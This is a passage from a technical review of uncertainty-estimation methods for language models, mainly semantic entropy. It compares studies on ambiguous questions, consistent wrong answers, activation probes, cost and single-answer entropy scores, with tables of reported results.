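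| Questions | Measure | One right answer | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Token entropy | 0.786 | 0.762 |
| AmbigQA | Agreement | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| MAQA, world knowledge | Token entropy | 0.810 | 0.701 |
| MAQA, world knowledge | Agreement | 0.875 | 0.852 |

Yang and colleagues attributed the small effect on AmbigQA to the way people phrase ambiguous questions. Most still seem to have a single answer, so the model picks one interpretation and answers that. Tomov and colleagues had reworded the same kind of question to invite any of several answers, which encourages more varied answers. They also graded models on the whole distribution of answers, while the MAQA study graded them on whether the answers they gave were right. A model that always picks the same valid interpretation would therefore score well on the MAQA study's measure but badly on the one Tomov and colleagues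 used.

Asking for a complete list also helps explain why agreement held up on MAQA. A model that has learned all three components of the fire triangle can name them all every time, so its responses agree. When a question has a short, definite list of answers, a developer can remove much of the aleatoric uncertainty by asking for the whole list.

Goloburda and colleagues came closest to testing semantic entropy itself on this point. They turned MAQA questions into 539 sets of three: a question with one right answer, a question that accepts any of several, and a vague question that lacks some necessary detail. A vague version of a question about football, for instance, might ask which club first won "all three of those tournaments" without naming them. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 if rejecting the riskiest answers works no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1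 if the ranking is perfect. Semantic entropy scored:

| Chat model | One right answer | Any of several | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.432 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.391 |

For two of the three models, semantic entropy worked about as well on questions with several right answers as on questions with one. Chat models probably tend to repeat one answer when they can produce several correct ones, and vary their answers mainly when they can't produce any. But Gemma's score dropped substantially, so a developer can't assume a given model will behave this way.

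Vague questions lowered the score for all three models. The only acceptable responses were to ask for clarification or decline to answer, which the models almost never did. They usually chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. When a model chooses the same interpretation every time, semantic entropy is low and the check raises no warning.

### Trying to separate the two

Several methods try to measure epistemic uncertainty by using more than the answers to a single prompt. In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which puts a possible answer into the prompt and asks the question again. The suggested answer should change the model's response less if the model has learned the subject than if it hasn't. The method measures how strongly later answers depend on earlier ones, as a form of mutual information.

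Models can also follow a suggested answer even when they would otherwise give a better one. Tomov and colleagues found that iterative prompting did about as badly as semantic entropy, scoring 0.53 to 0.60 on the reworded MAQA questions. In a later test on AmbigQA with Qwen3 14B, iterative prompting had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.014, about the same as rejecting answers at random.

Hou and colleagues proposed varying the question instead, also in 2024. Take "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", an example from Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*. It could mean a team or a player. A second model writes out these clarifications, and the first model answers each of them several times. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

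*H*(*Y*) = average of *H*(*Y* | *C*) + *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *Y* is the answer and *C* the clarification. The average entropy within each clarification counts as epistemic, because the model is still unsure after learning what the question means. The mutual information *I* counts as aleatoric, because it measures how much the answer depends on the interpretation.

Suppose the model always names the Yankees when the question is clarified to ask for the team, but names two players equally often when it is clarified to ask for the player. The entropy is 0 for the first clarification and 0.69 nats for the second, so the epistemic part is their average, 0.35 nats. Pooling the answers gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, with a total entropy of 1.04 nats. Subtracting the epistemic part leaves 0.69 nats of aleatoric uncertainty.

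Walha and colleagues kept this split but replaced clusters with degrees of similarity between answers, using the same kind of matrix entropy as kernel language entropy. They called the result spectral uncertainty. In their tests, GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarifications per question and the model answered each one ten times. The AUROCs for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones, on 200 AmbigQA questions and a synthetic set of instructions called AmbigInst, were:

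| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Clarifications with clusters | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral uncertainty | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

The total score also predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA better than semantic entropy (0.919 vs. 0.847 for Phi-4, and 0.848 vs. 0.716 for Llama 4). However, it used up to ten times as many answers, along with clarifications from a strong model. The researchers also didn't test the epistemic score separately, though that is the score that should indicate ignorance.

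Clarifications can't help with the fire question, because it is already clear. The model would still vary between heat, fuel and oxygen after every rewording, and the method would count this variation as ignorance. The method can separate vague questions from gaps in knowledge, but it can't separate those gaps from clear questions with several right answers.

A simpler approach is to estimate how ambiguous a question is and interpret the uncertainty score accordingly. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. They combined the two predictions according to how likely the question was to be ambiguous. With semantic entropy as the only uncertainty score, the prediction rejection ratios for Qwen3 14B were:

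| Dataset | No ambiguity signal | True ambiguity labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |

Surprisingly, predicted ambiguity helped more than the true labels. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggested that a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. But on TriviaQA, predicted ambiguity raised the score of iterative prompting from 0.204 to 0.568, while true labels lowered it slightly. The ambiguity predictor had probably picked up direct evidence of errors, so the middle column is a better guide to how much knowing about ambiguity helps. The gain also shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02 when the error predictors used all six of the study's uncertainty scores. The researchers chose their settings using the same questions on which they reported results, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

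### Asking the user to clarify

The most direct way to handle a vague question is to ask what the user meant. Models rarely do this unprompted. On the vague questions written by Goloburda and colleagues, Llama asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, Qwen 0.7% and Gemma never. Developers who want a system to ask therefore need to instruct it to do so or add a separate check that detects vague questions.

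Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, built such a check for medical questions. They took multiple-choice questions from three existing datasets and had a language model such as GPT-4o make them vague by leaving out details, using broader words or adding small contradictions. One original question describes a 23-year-old woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and feels burning when she urinates, and gives her temperature, blood pressure and examination results. The vague version mentions only a pregnant woman with worsening pain and asks how best to help her. Two people reviewed 200 rewritten questions and judged 96% of them ambiguous.

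The check is a probe that reads the model's activations just before the model starts to answer. The researchers trained it on 240 questions, each in a clear and a vague version. On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the probe distinguished vague questions from clear ones with AUROCs of 0.89 to nearly 1.00, while semantic entropy scored between 0.45 and 0.62. The model doesn't have to generate extra answers, but the probe does need access to its activations, which most commercial services don't provide.

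Liu and colleagues then gave the models only the vague versions. Whenever the probe flagged a question, the program replaced it with the original, as if the user had supplied every missing detail. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. Using the model's own ratings of clarity to choose which questions to clarify raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points.

This shows how much missing details can matter, but it is weaker evidence of how useful the probe is. Every question in the accuracy test was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have got the full benefit. A real patient may not know their blood pressure or which symptoms are relevant. The grading also accepted only the original exam answer, even where another answer might have been reasonable for the vague version.

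The near-perfect detection probably won't carry over to ordinary questions either. In the published example, the clear version is a long clinical description and the vague one is a few plain sentences, so a probe could do well by recognising length or style. On AmbigQA, where people wrote the ambiguous questions naturally, Staliūnaitė and colleagues' ambiguity predictors reached AUROCs of only 0.69 to 0.73. At that level, a system would either miss many vague questions or often ask for clarification it didn't need.

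## Answers that are consistent and wrong

Semantic entropy can raise a false alarm when a question has several right answers, and it gives no warning when a model keeps repeating one wrong answer. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia.

Suppose the model gives Sydney a probability of 99% and Canberra, the right answer, 1%. Ten samples have a 90% chance of all being Sydney, which makes the semantic entropy zero. A second model with the two probabilities swapped is almost always right but has the same chance of scoring zero. More samples wouldn't distinguish the two models, because both scores would converge to 0.06 nats. A higher temperature wouldn't either, because it would spread out both models' answers by the same amount.

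Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's press release, and added that AI is most dangerous when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic". A systematic error affects everyone who asks the same question, and a user who checks the answer by asking again is falsely reassured.

### Errors that survive fifteen repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They counted an error as consistent if fifteen answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong reply. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger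 share of their mistakes.

The low temperature probably inflates the count. Suppose one token decides between two answers, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the wrong one a probability of 90%. The chance of fifteen identical wrong answers is then 21%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 99%, and the chance of fifteen in a row rises to 83%. Some of these errors would have shown up in the more varied samples that Farquhar and colleagues used.

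Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods detect each kind of error. The table averages their AUROCs over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and both datasets:

| Method | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability of one answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
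| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The contrast for semantic entropy arises partly because the researchers selected the consistent errors for their lack of variation. If all of those errors score zero, none can score higher than a right answer. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also score zero, and it can't exceed 0.5. The other rows are better evidence that consistent errors are hard to detect, because every method did worse on them, including probes that read the model's activations instead of relying on repeated samples.

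### A floor under the error rate

Consistent errors limit how safe selective answering can become. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of the answers have zero semantic entropy, and nine of those 60 are wrong. A system that answers only those 60 questions has a selective risk of 15%. Tightening the threshold can't reduce this risk, because all 60 answers have the same score and the system can only keep or reject them together.

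*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* found this pattern in real data. On TriviaQA, many answers from Qwen3 4B, a small open model, had a semantic entropy of about zero, including both right and wrong ones. With Ministral 8B on BioASQ's biomedical questions, semantic entropy could bring the selective risk down to 15% only if the system declined almost every question.

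This can mislead a developer who chooses a threshold in the usual way, by finding the highest one that keeps the error rate on graded questions below a target. When the researchers chose thresholds for Ministral this way with strict targets, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. The AUROC doesn't reveal such a floor in the error rate, because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers. A method can score well by ranking the obviously uncertain answers correctly and still fail to separate right from wrong among the answers a cautious system would give.

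### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions are a natural place to look for consistent errors. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used TruthfulQA's 817 questions to compare several methods with probes trained to recognise correct answers. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
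| Mistral 7B | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The probes' lead is large, but the test was easier for them than real use would be. TruthfulQA comes with right and wrong answers to each question, and Cho and colleagues tested the probes on these prewritten answers instead of the models' own. They left the harder case, in which a model writes freely, to future work. Semantic entropy also can't distinguish a question's right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives one score for the whole question.

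Semantic entropy does not always fail on misconceptions, either. The corrected estimate by Aichberger and colleagues reached 0.864 on TruthfulQA with the answers that an OPT model actually gave. OPT is an old base model, and its wrong answers may have varied more than those of a model with further training.

The probes' advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. With Qwen2 7B, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three other datasets, and a simple rule based on activations scored between 0.91 and 0.97. Reading activations seems to help most when the model is confident but wrong.

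### False claims that follow false claims

In a long answer, one invented fact can lead to others. If a model has wrongly written that a scientist worked in Leeds, it may then invent a laboratory there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied this pattern in answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A version of Claude with web search split each answer into claims and checked whether the evidence supported them. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after an unsupported one as after a supported one. For the largest model, the ratio was 1.71.

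Chakrabarti then found that semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run. The later claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 compared with 2,858). Chakrabarti concluded that methods like semantic entropy miss the most common kind of fabrication.

A detail that the model invented only once can get a low score and look as consistent as one that it always repeats. The program generated 25 new answers to the original prompt, labelled each one according to whether it implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and calculated the entropy of the labels. If 24 answers don't mention the invented laboratory and one contradicts it, the entropy is 0.17 nats, which is the average for Qwen3 8B's later false claims. This problem is especially likely for later claims, because the new answers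 start from the prompt and may never mention Leeds.

Farquhar and colleagues' procedure for biographies avoids the problem by asking questions about each claim. Chakrabarti also reported no AUROC and no scores for supported claims, so the drop may not make false claims harder to tell from true ones. The experiment is better evidence that errors in long answers build on each other than that semantic entropy misses them.

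### The charge that it is only clustering

In *Position*, Chen and colleagues used the problem of consistent errors to object to most research on language models' uncertainty. They argued that the usual methods are forms of unsupervised clustering, which means sorting data into groups without knowing the right groups in advance. Statisticians can measure how tight and well separated the groups are, but these measurements don't show whether the groups mean anything. Similarly, tightly grouped answers show that a model is stable but don't show that it is right. Chen and colleagues concluded that these methods fail as a practical safeguard.

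For semantic entropy, the first premise is plainly true, since the program sorts answers into clusters. It is much less convincing for P(True), for which the model judges a single answer. Chen and colleagues supported the premise with a plot in which the model's activations separate into regions of high and low P(True). But the model computes P(True) from its activations, so we should expect some separation even if nothing like clustering takes place. P(True) also averaged 0.66 on the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues collected, so it contains some information about truth that agreement between samples doesn't.

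Chen and colleagues also compared the tenth of questions that each method rated most uncertain, using Qwen2.5 32B and a set of science questions. The overlap they reported implies that semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15% of those questions, when chance alone would give 10%. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the scores are unreliable. It also suggests that the methods measure different things, in which case they may not all fail on the same errors.

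The inference from "does not measure truth" to "fails as a safeguard" is even weaker. A thermometer doesn't measure infection, but a high reading is still a reason to see a doctor. Chen and colleagues replied to this kind of objection that high average scores come mostly from easy cases, in which the model is visibly unsure, and that the correlation does not hold for confident errors. They are right about confident errors, but the mistakes in easy cases are real too, and catching them is useful as long as users don't treat a low uncertainty score as proof that an answer is correct.

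Farquhar and colleagues claimed only to detect confabulations, and Farquhar called semantic uncertainty "only part of the story" in the press release, so *Position* doesn't refute their main claim. But according to the same release, the method was much better than earlier ones at spotting questions that a model would probably answer wrongly, and the tests behind that statement counted every kind of error. A reader could easily have taken the method for a general error detector, and the objection does apply to anyone who uses it as one.

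Chen and colleagues also proposed better tests. One measures how many errors a method catches when it flags at most one in a thousand right answers. This wouldn't expose the problem very well, because such a strict limit requires a high threshold, and the method would then flag only the most scattered answers. Their proposal to calculate the AUROC separately for the answers with the lowest uncertainty fits the problem better.

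They also recommended conformal prediction, in which a system returns a set of answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. If a score treats consistent errors as safe, the sets must be larger to reach 90%, so the weakness shows up in their size. But this method also requires graded questions, and a large average size doesn't show which answers are wrong.

### Training on right and wrong answers

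Chen and colleagues exempted probes trained on correctness from their criticism, because these learn from answers that someone has graded. Such a probe can give different scores to two answers that the model repeats equally often. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, the probe reads the model's activations on the question and predicts whether the answer will be right. It spread out the Qwen answers that had zero semantic entropy, and often gave the wrong ones a higher risk. On TriviaQA as a whole, though, neither method was always better:

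| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

The two scores were only moderately correlated, so the researchers combined them with a small statistical model. The combination generally detected errors better than entropy alone, and it lowered the floor for Ministral on BioASQ. The clearest exception was MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the error rate closer to the target. The researchers trained the combination on the same questions as the probe, which may slightly inflate its results. They also tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

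Probes need labels, but sometimes not many. Cho and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with a simple rule. They averaged the activations for right and wrong answers separately, then checked which average a new answer's activations were closer to. For GPT-2, this rule had an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled examples and 0.76 with 100. For Qwen2 7B, it reached 0.91 with 400. A hospital could grade that many answers, but it would need experts and would have to repeat the grading for each new model, because probes did not transfer reliably between models.

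Like the classifier in the 2024 study, probes can do worse on new kinds of questions. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, where the average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model. On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rate wrong answers as safer than right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, which shows that the activations did contain a signal, but in a different direction from the one the probes had learned on TruthfulQA.

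Training on several datasets at once substantially raised the average on unfamiliar datasets, to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models. The probes from Tan and colleagues had a smaller drop to begin with, averaging 0.81 on consistent errors from their own dataset and 0.75 on those from the other. The two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ, both contain short factual questions, so switching between them was a smaller change than moving from misconceptions to another format. A developer can't know in advance whether new questions will be a small change or a large one.

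### Other models and outside sources

Models often don't share their consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. A second model would therefore give a different answer, or at least inconsistent answers, on most of the questions that the first consistently gets wrong.

To use this, they showed the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised the average AUROC on consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, or from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on the other dataset. The second model only has to read the answer once, without generating anything.

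The improvement depended on the choice of second model. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the model's own probe scored 0.825 on consistent errors. Adding a 3B Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70B one raised it to 0.879. With the larger model, most of the benefit came from the second probe, which scored 0.874 alone. A second model with much more knowledge can catch the first model's mistakes, but a developer might then prefer to use the second model to answer the question. The method also still needs graded examples and access to activations.

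A check against an outside source doesn't depend on any model's confidence. Chen and colleagues proposed, but didn't test, splitting an answer into single claims and comparing each with search results, databases or, for logical claims, a program that checks proofs. Chakrabarti's similar web-search checker supplied the labels for the study, so the study can't show how often the checker was right. Outside checks have an advantage for questions like the capital of Australia, which any reference work can settle. They are less reliable for popular misconceptions, because a search may return pages that repeat the same mistake.

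### Whether further training makes errors more uniform

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant, a stage called post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that base models are usually well calibrated over meanings. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and took the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, answers with a confidence of 70% are right about 70% of the time.

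They attributed this to how base models learn. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its confidence was 70%, it could predict its training text better by lowering its confidence in those cases. Ordinary training should correct such mismatches if the model can tell from the question how its answers will be distributed. Consistent errors should therefore be rare in a calibrated model, since answers with a confidence of 98% are wrong only about 2% of the time. That rate is an average over a set of questions, so the model can still be consistently wrong on most of a test made up of misconceptions.

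Training that rewards preferred answers provides no such guarantee. Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family of Mistral models, calibration stayed fairly good after training on example answers but became much worse after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased calibration error by 13.1%.

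In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and counted how often all ten fell into one cluster, which makes semantic entropy zero. This happened on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5% with the post-trained version.

The effect was much smaller in other model families. The share was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 4.0% for a Mistral model after preference optimisation and 0.5% for Tulu 3, whose training also included preference optimisation. Post-training therefore does not inevitably make answers uniform. The shares also depend on the clustering method. In Liu's main test, 40% of questions had a single cluster when the program compared words, and 79% when it compared sentence encodings. These counts include correct answers, which a developer would want to be uniform.

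Long reasoning before an answer has mixed effects. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that it makes errors more consistent. The paper also cites an experiment by Ding that sampled 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1. On the hard science questions where more than 80% of the answers agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. The questions were multiple choice, and some of the agreement came from the position of the options, so the figure may be lower for open questions.

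In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b declined to answer one question after reasoning briefly. When it reasoned for longer, its wording went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly confident, without it looking anything up. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models an economics exam five times and found that misleading details damaged their reasoning but left their answers about as consistent as before.

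*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) interrupted models at several points in their reasoning and made them answer. The entropy of the answers fell as the reasoning went on and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. But those answers all continued the same chain of reasoning, while semantic entropy compares answers from separate runs. Two runs can each end with low entropy but different answers.

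Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step through school maths problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but many runs reached a different one. Post-trained models were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder ones. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make answers uniform, and the risk of consistent wrong answers seems greatest where the model lacks a fact that it can't work out by reasoning.

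Developers could also train models so that agreement between sampled answers is a better sign that they are correct. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposed rewarding a model for correct answers and for how well the agreement between its samples matches their correctness, so that training doesn't reinforce shared mistakes. The method needs questions with known answers, so it is easier to apply to trivia than to the unusual questions on which users most need a warning.

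## Cheaper checks and what each one costs

Semantic entropy requires generating extra answers to every question, even when the model repeats the same wrong answer and comparing the answers doesn't expose the error. Cheaper checks use a single answer, or only the question, but they have other requirements, such as token probabilities, activations, graded examples or training beforehand.

### The price of ten more answers

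The cost of a sampling method grows roughly in line with the number of answers, as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, give the cost of semantic entropy as approximately

*M* × (*Q* + *A*) × *c* + the cost of the comparisons,

where *M* is the number of sampled answers, *Q* and *A* are the lengths of the question and the answer in tokens, and *c* is the cost of running the model for one token.

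Suppose, using invented prices, that a provider charges $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes, including any reasoning before the answer. One user asks a 100-token question and gets a 30-token answer. Another submits a 1,000-token problem, and the model reasons for 30,000 tokens before giving a short answer. In both cases, the ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one, and sorting them takes at least 11 comparisons, or 22 judgements. For each judgement, the judge reads the question, two final answers and some instructions.

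| | Short answer | Long reasoning run |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | $0.0005 | $0.30 |
| Ten more answers | $0.005 | $3.02 |
| Comparisons by the same model | $0.011 | $0.05 |
| Comparisons by a model at a tenth of the price | $0.001 | $0.005 |

For short answers, the comparisons can cost twice as much as the samples, so the easiest way to save money is to use a cheaper judge. A small entailment model run on the developer's own hardware costs even less. For long reasoning runs, the choice of judge hardly affects the total, because the samples account for nearly all of it. With the cheaper judge, checking 100,000 questions would cost about $610 for short answers and more than $300,000 for reasoning runs.

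OATML's estimate of pennies per query is therefore right for short answers but too low for models that reason at length. At these prices, even five samples of the reasoning run would cost $1.51.

Checking also adds delay. If the provider generates the ten answers at the same time, the user waits only for the slowest one and then for the comparisons, but the price stays the same. Phillips and colleagues were mainly concerned about agents, systems in which a model takes many steps in a row, and the delays add up if every step is checked.

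### Predicting semantic entropy from activations

In June 2024, the same month Gal called the cost small, Gal also co-authored a paper that treated it as an obstacle. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at five to ten times that of an ordinary answer and says this might limit the method to the most critical uses. The two claims are consistent, since Gal was talking about cases where reliability matters, but the paper suggests that the group expected most developers not to pay.

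Their alternative was a probe that predicts whether semantic entropy will be high. To train it, the program has the model write its most likely answer to each training question and stores the activations at one layer and one token. It then samples ten more answers and computes their semantic entropy by counting. Next, it divides the questions into a high group and a low group, choosing the cut-off that keeps the entropies in each group closest to the group's average. If five questions had entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.03 and 1.28 nats, the cut-off would fall between 0.33 and 1.03. The probe itself is a logistic regression,

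*P*(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. No one has to grade any answers, because the training target comes from the model's own samples.

The probe can use the activations at the end of the answer or at the last token of the question. Using the question's last token is slightly less accurate, but it lets a system decline to answer before the model has written anything.

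Kossen and colleagues found that the probes distinguished high entropy from low with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95. To check that the probes respond to the model's uncertainty and not just to the type of question, they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats. The probe's predictions also fell, although it was trained only on questions without passages.

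The probes were worse at predicting wrong answers than semantic entropy itself. Correctness probes are a more useful comparison because they need equally little compute to run. The two kinds of probe did about equally well on familiar kinds of questions, but on kinds missing from the training data, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.11 higher on average, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggested that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on the outside world, so a correctness probe may learn clues that work only for one dataset.

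A probe trained to predict semantic entropy would miss consistent errors even if its predictions were perfect, because those errors have low semantic entropy.

### Semantic self-distillation

A semantic entropy probe gives one number per question. Phillips and colleagues instead trained a small "student" network to predict the whole distribution of answers that sampling would produce.

For each of 4,000 training questions, the language model wrote 32 answers at a temperature of 1. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and the researchers compressed each vector to 16 numbers. The student receives the language model's activations at the last token of the question and predicts where the answers will fall in this 16-dimensional space. Its prediction is a weighted sum of up to ten bell curves:

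*q*(*z* | *h*) = ∑ *π*ₖ *N*(*z*; *μ*ₖ, *σ*ₖ²).

Here *z* is a position in the space and *h* is the activations. From *h*, the student calculates a centre *μ*ₖ, a width *σ*ₖ and a weight *π*ₖ for each bell curve *N*. Training makes the 32 sampled answers as probable as possible under this prediction. For the sotorasib question, an ideal student would predict a large peak at answers naming G12C and smaller peaks at G12D and G12V.

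The uncertainty score is the Rényi entropy of the prediction with *α* = 2, which has an exact formula for bell curves:

*H*₂ = −ln ∫ *q*(*z* | *h*)² d*z* = −ln ∑ᵢ∑ⱼ *π*ᵢ *π*ⱼ *N*(*μ*ᵢ; *μ*ⱼ, *σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ⱼ²).

The double sum is large when the peaks are narrow and close together, which makes the entropy low. Replacing one peak with two equally narrow peaks far apart, each with half the weight, adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the entropy. Semantic entropy rises by the same amount when a model splits its answers evenly between two meanings instead of giving answers that all share one meaning.

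The student has at most about 10 million parameters, so running it takes almost no compute compared with a language model with billions. Training it takes 128,000 sampled answers, the same number as 12,800 checks with ten samples each. Not counting the comparisons, the method therefore starts to save compute after about 12,800 questions, regardless of how much compute each answer takes. Developers who already generate many answers per question while training a model with rewards could reuse those answers.

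Averaged over seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the student had an AUROC of 0.708 on TriviaQA. Phillips and colleagues called this competitive with sampling because a simple measure of the spread of the 32 sampled answers' vectors scored 0.699. But both scores used vectors compressed to 16 numbers. With 128 numbers, the sampled spread scored 0.757 and the student scored 0.703. Semantic entropy, which compares the answers by entailment, scored 0.804.

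The embeddings may be part of the problem. Hoche and colleagues found that the encoder can miss a change in the key fact. If it does, the student will learn to predict one peak where there should be three.

The student can also score a finished answer by how probable it is under the prediction. This score distinguished the model's answer from an answer to some other question with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99, but it distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.62. It could help catch a system that has pulled the wrong document or stored reply, but it is a poor check for factual errors.

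How well the student worked depended heavily on the language model. For models where the student's predicted uncertainty tracked the spread of sampled answers poorly, it also detected errors poorly. Phillips and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure this agreement on held-out questions before using the method.

### Token entropies from one answer

Probes and student models need activations, which customers of a commercial service usually can't get. Token probabilities are more widely available, and the model already computes them when it writes its answer.

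The sotorasib example shows why token probabilities from a single run might be enough. The entropy at the token after "KRAS G12" is 0.90 nats, so one run reveals the uncertainty whichever letter the software draws. But if the answer is a sentence of twenty tokens and the other nineteen are certain, the average entropy is only 0.045 nats, which almost hides that uncertainty.

The Calibrated Entropy Score, which *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* introduced, therefore combines the average with the maximum. The program first collects the token entropies from a set of correct answers. Let *F*(*v*) be the share of those tokens with an entropy of *v* or less. The score for a new answer is

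√(*F*(average entropy) × *F*(maximum entropy)).

Suppose 60% of the tokens in the reference set have an entropy of 0.045 or less, and 95% have 0.90 or less. The sotorasib answer then scores √(0.60 × 0.95), or 0.75. For an answer with an average entropy of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.10, the shares might be 50% and 70%, for a score of 0.59.

The researchers, who work at the bank JPMorganChase, tested the score on ten models and eight datasets. It had a median AUROC of 0.653 and scored higher than semantic entropy in 72% of its comparisons with it. Their main statistical tests found no significant difference between the two, or between the score and kernel language entropy. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat semantic entropy on all eight datasets:

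| Dataset | Calibrated Entropy Score | Semantic entropy, by counting |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.698 | 0.636 |
| CoQA | 0.661 | 0.597 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 0.621 | 0.611 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.669 | 0.554 |
| NQ-Open | 0.700 | 0.672 |
| SQuAD | 0.744 | 0.665 |
| SVAMP | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.580 |

This is a good result for single-answer scores in general but a weak one for the new formula, because perplexity had practically the same median, 0.652. *F* never decreases, so applying it to the average alone would leave the order of the answers essentially unchanged, and only the maximum can add anything to the ranking. The researchers also compared 44 ways of combining such statistics on the same experiments and confirmed that theirs had the best average rank. Choosing a formula this way could easily produce a lead of 0.001. *F* does provide a common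 scale from 0 to 1, which makes it easier to reuse a threshold for another model.

The score also works without graded answers. The median AUROC was the same when the program built *F* from all the answers, right and wrong, as one would expect if *F* mostly changes the scale.

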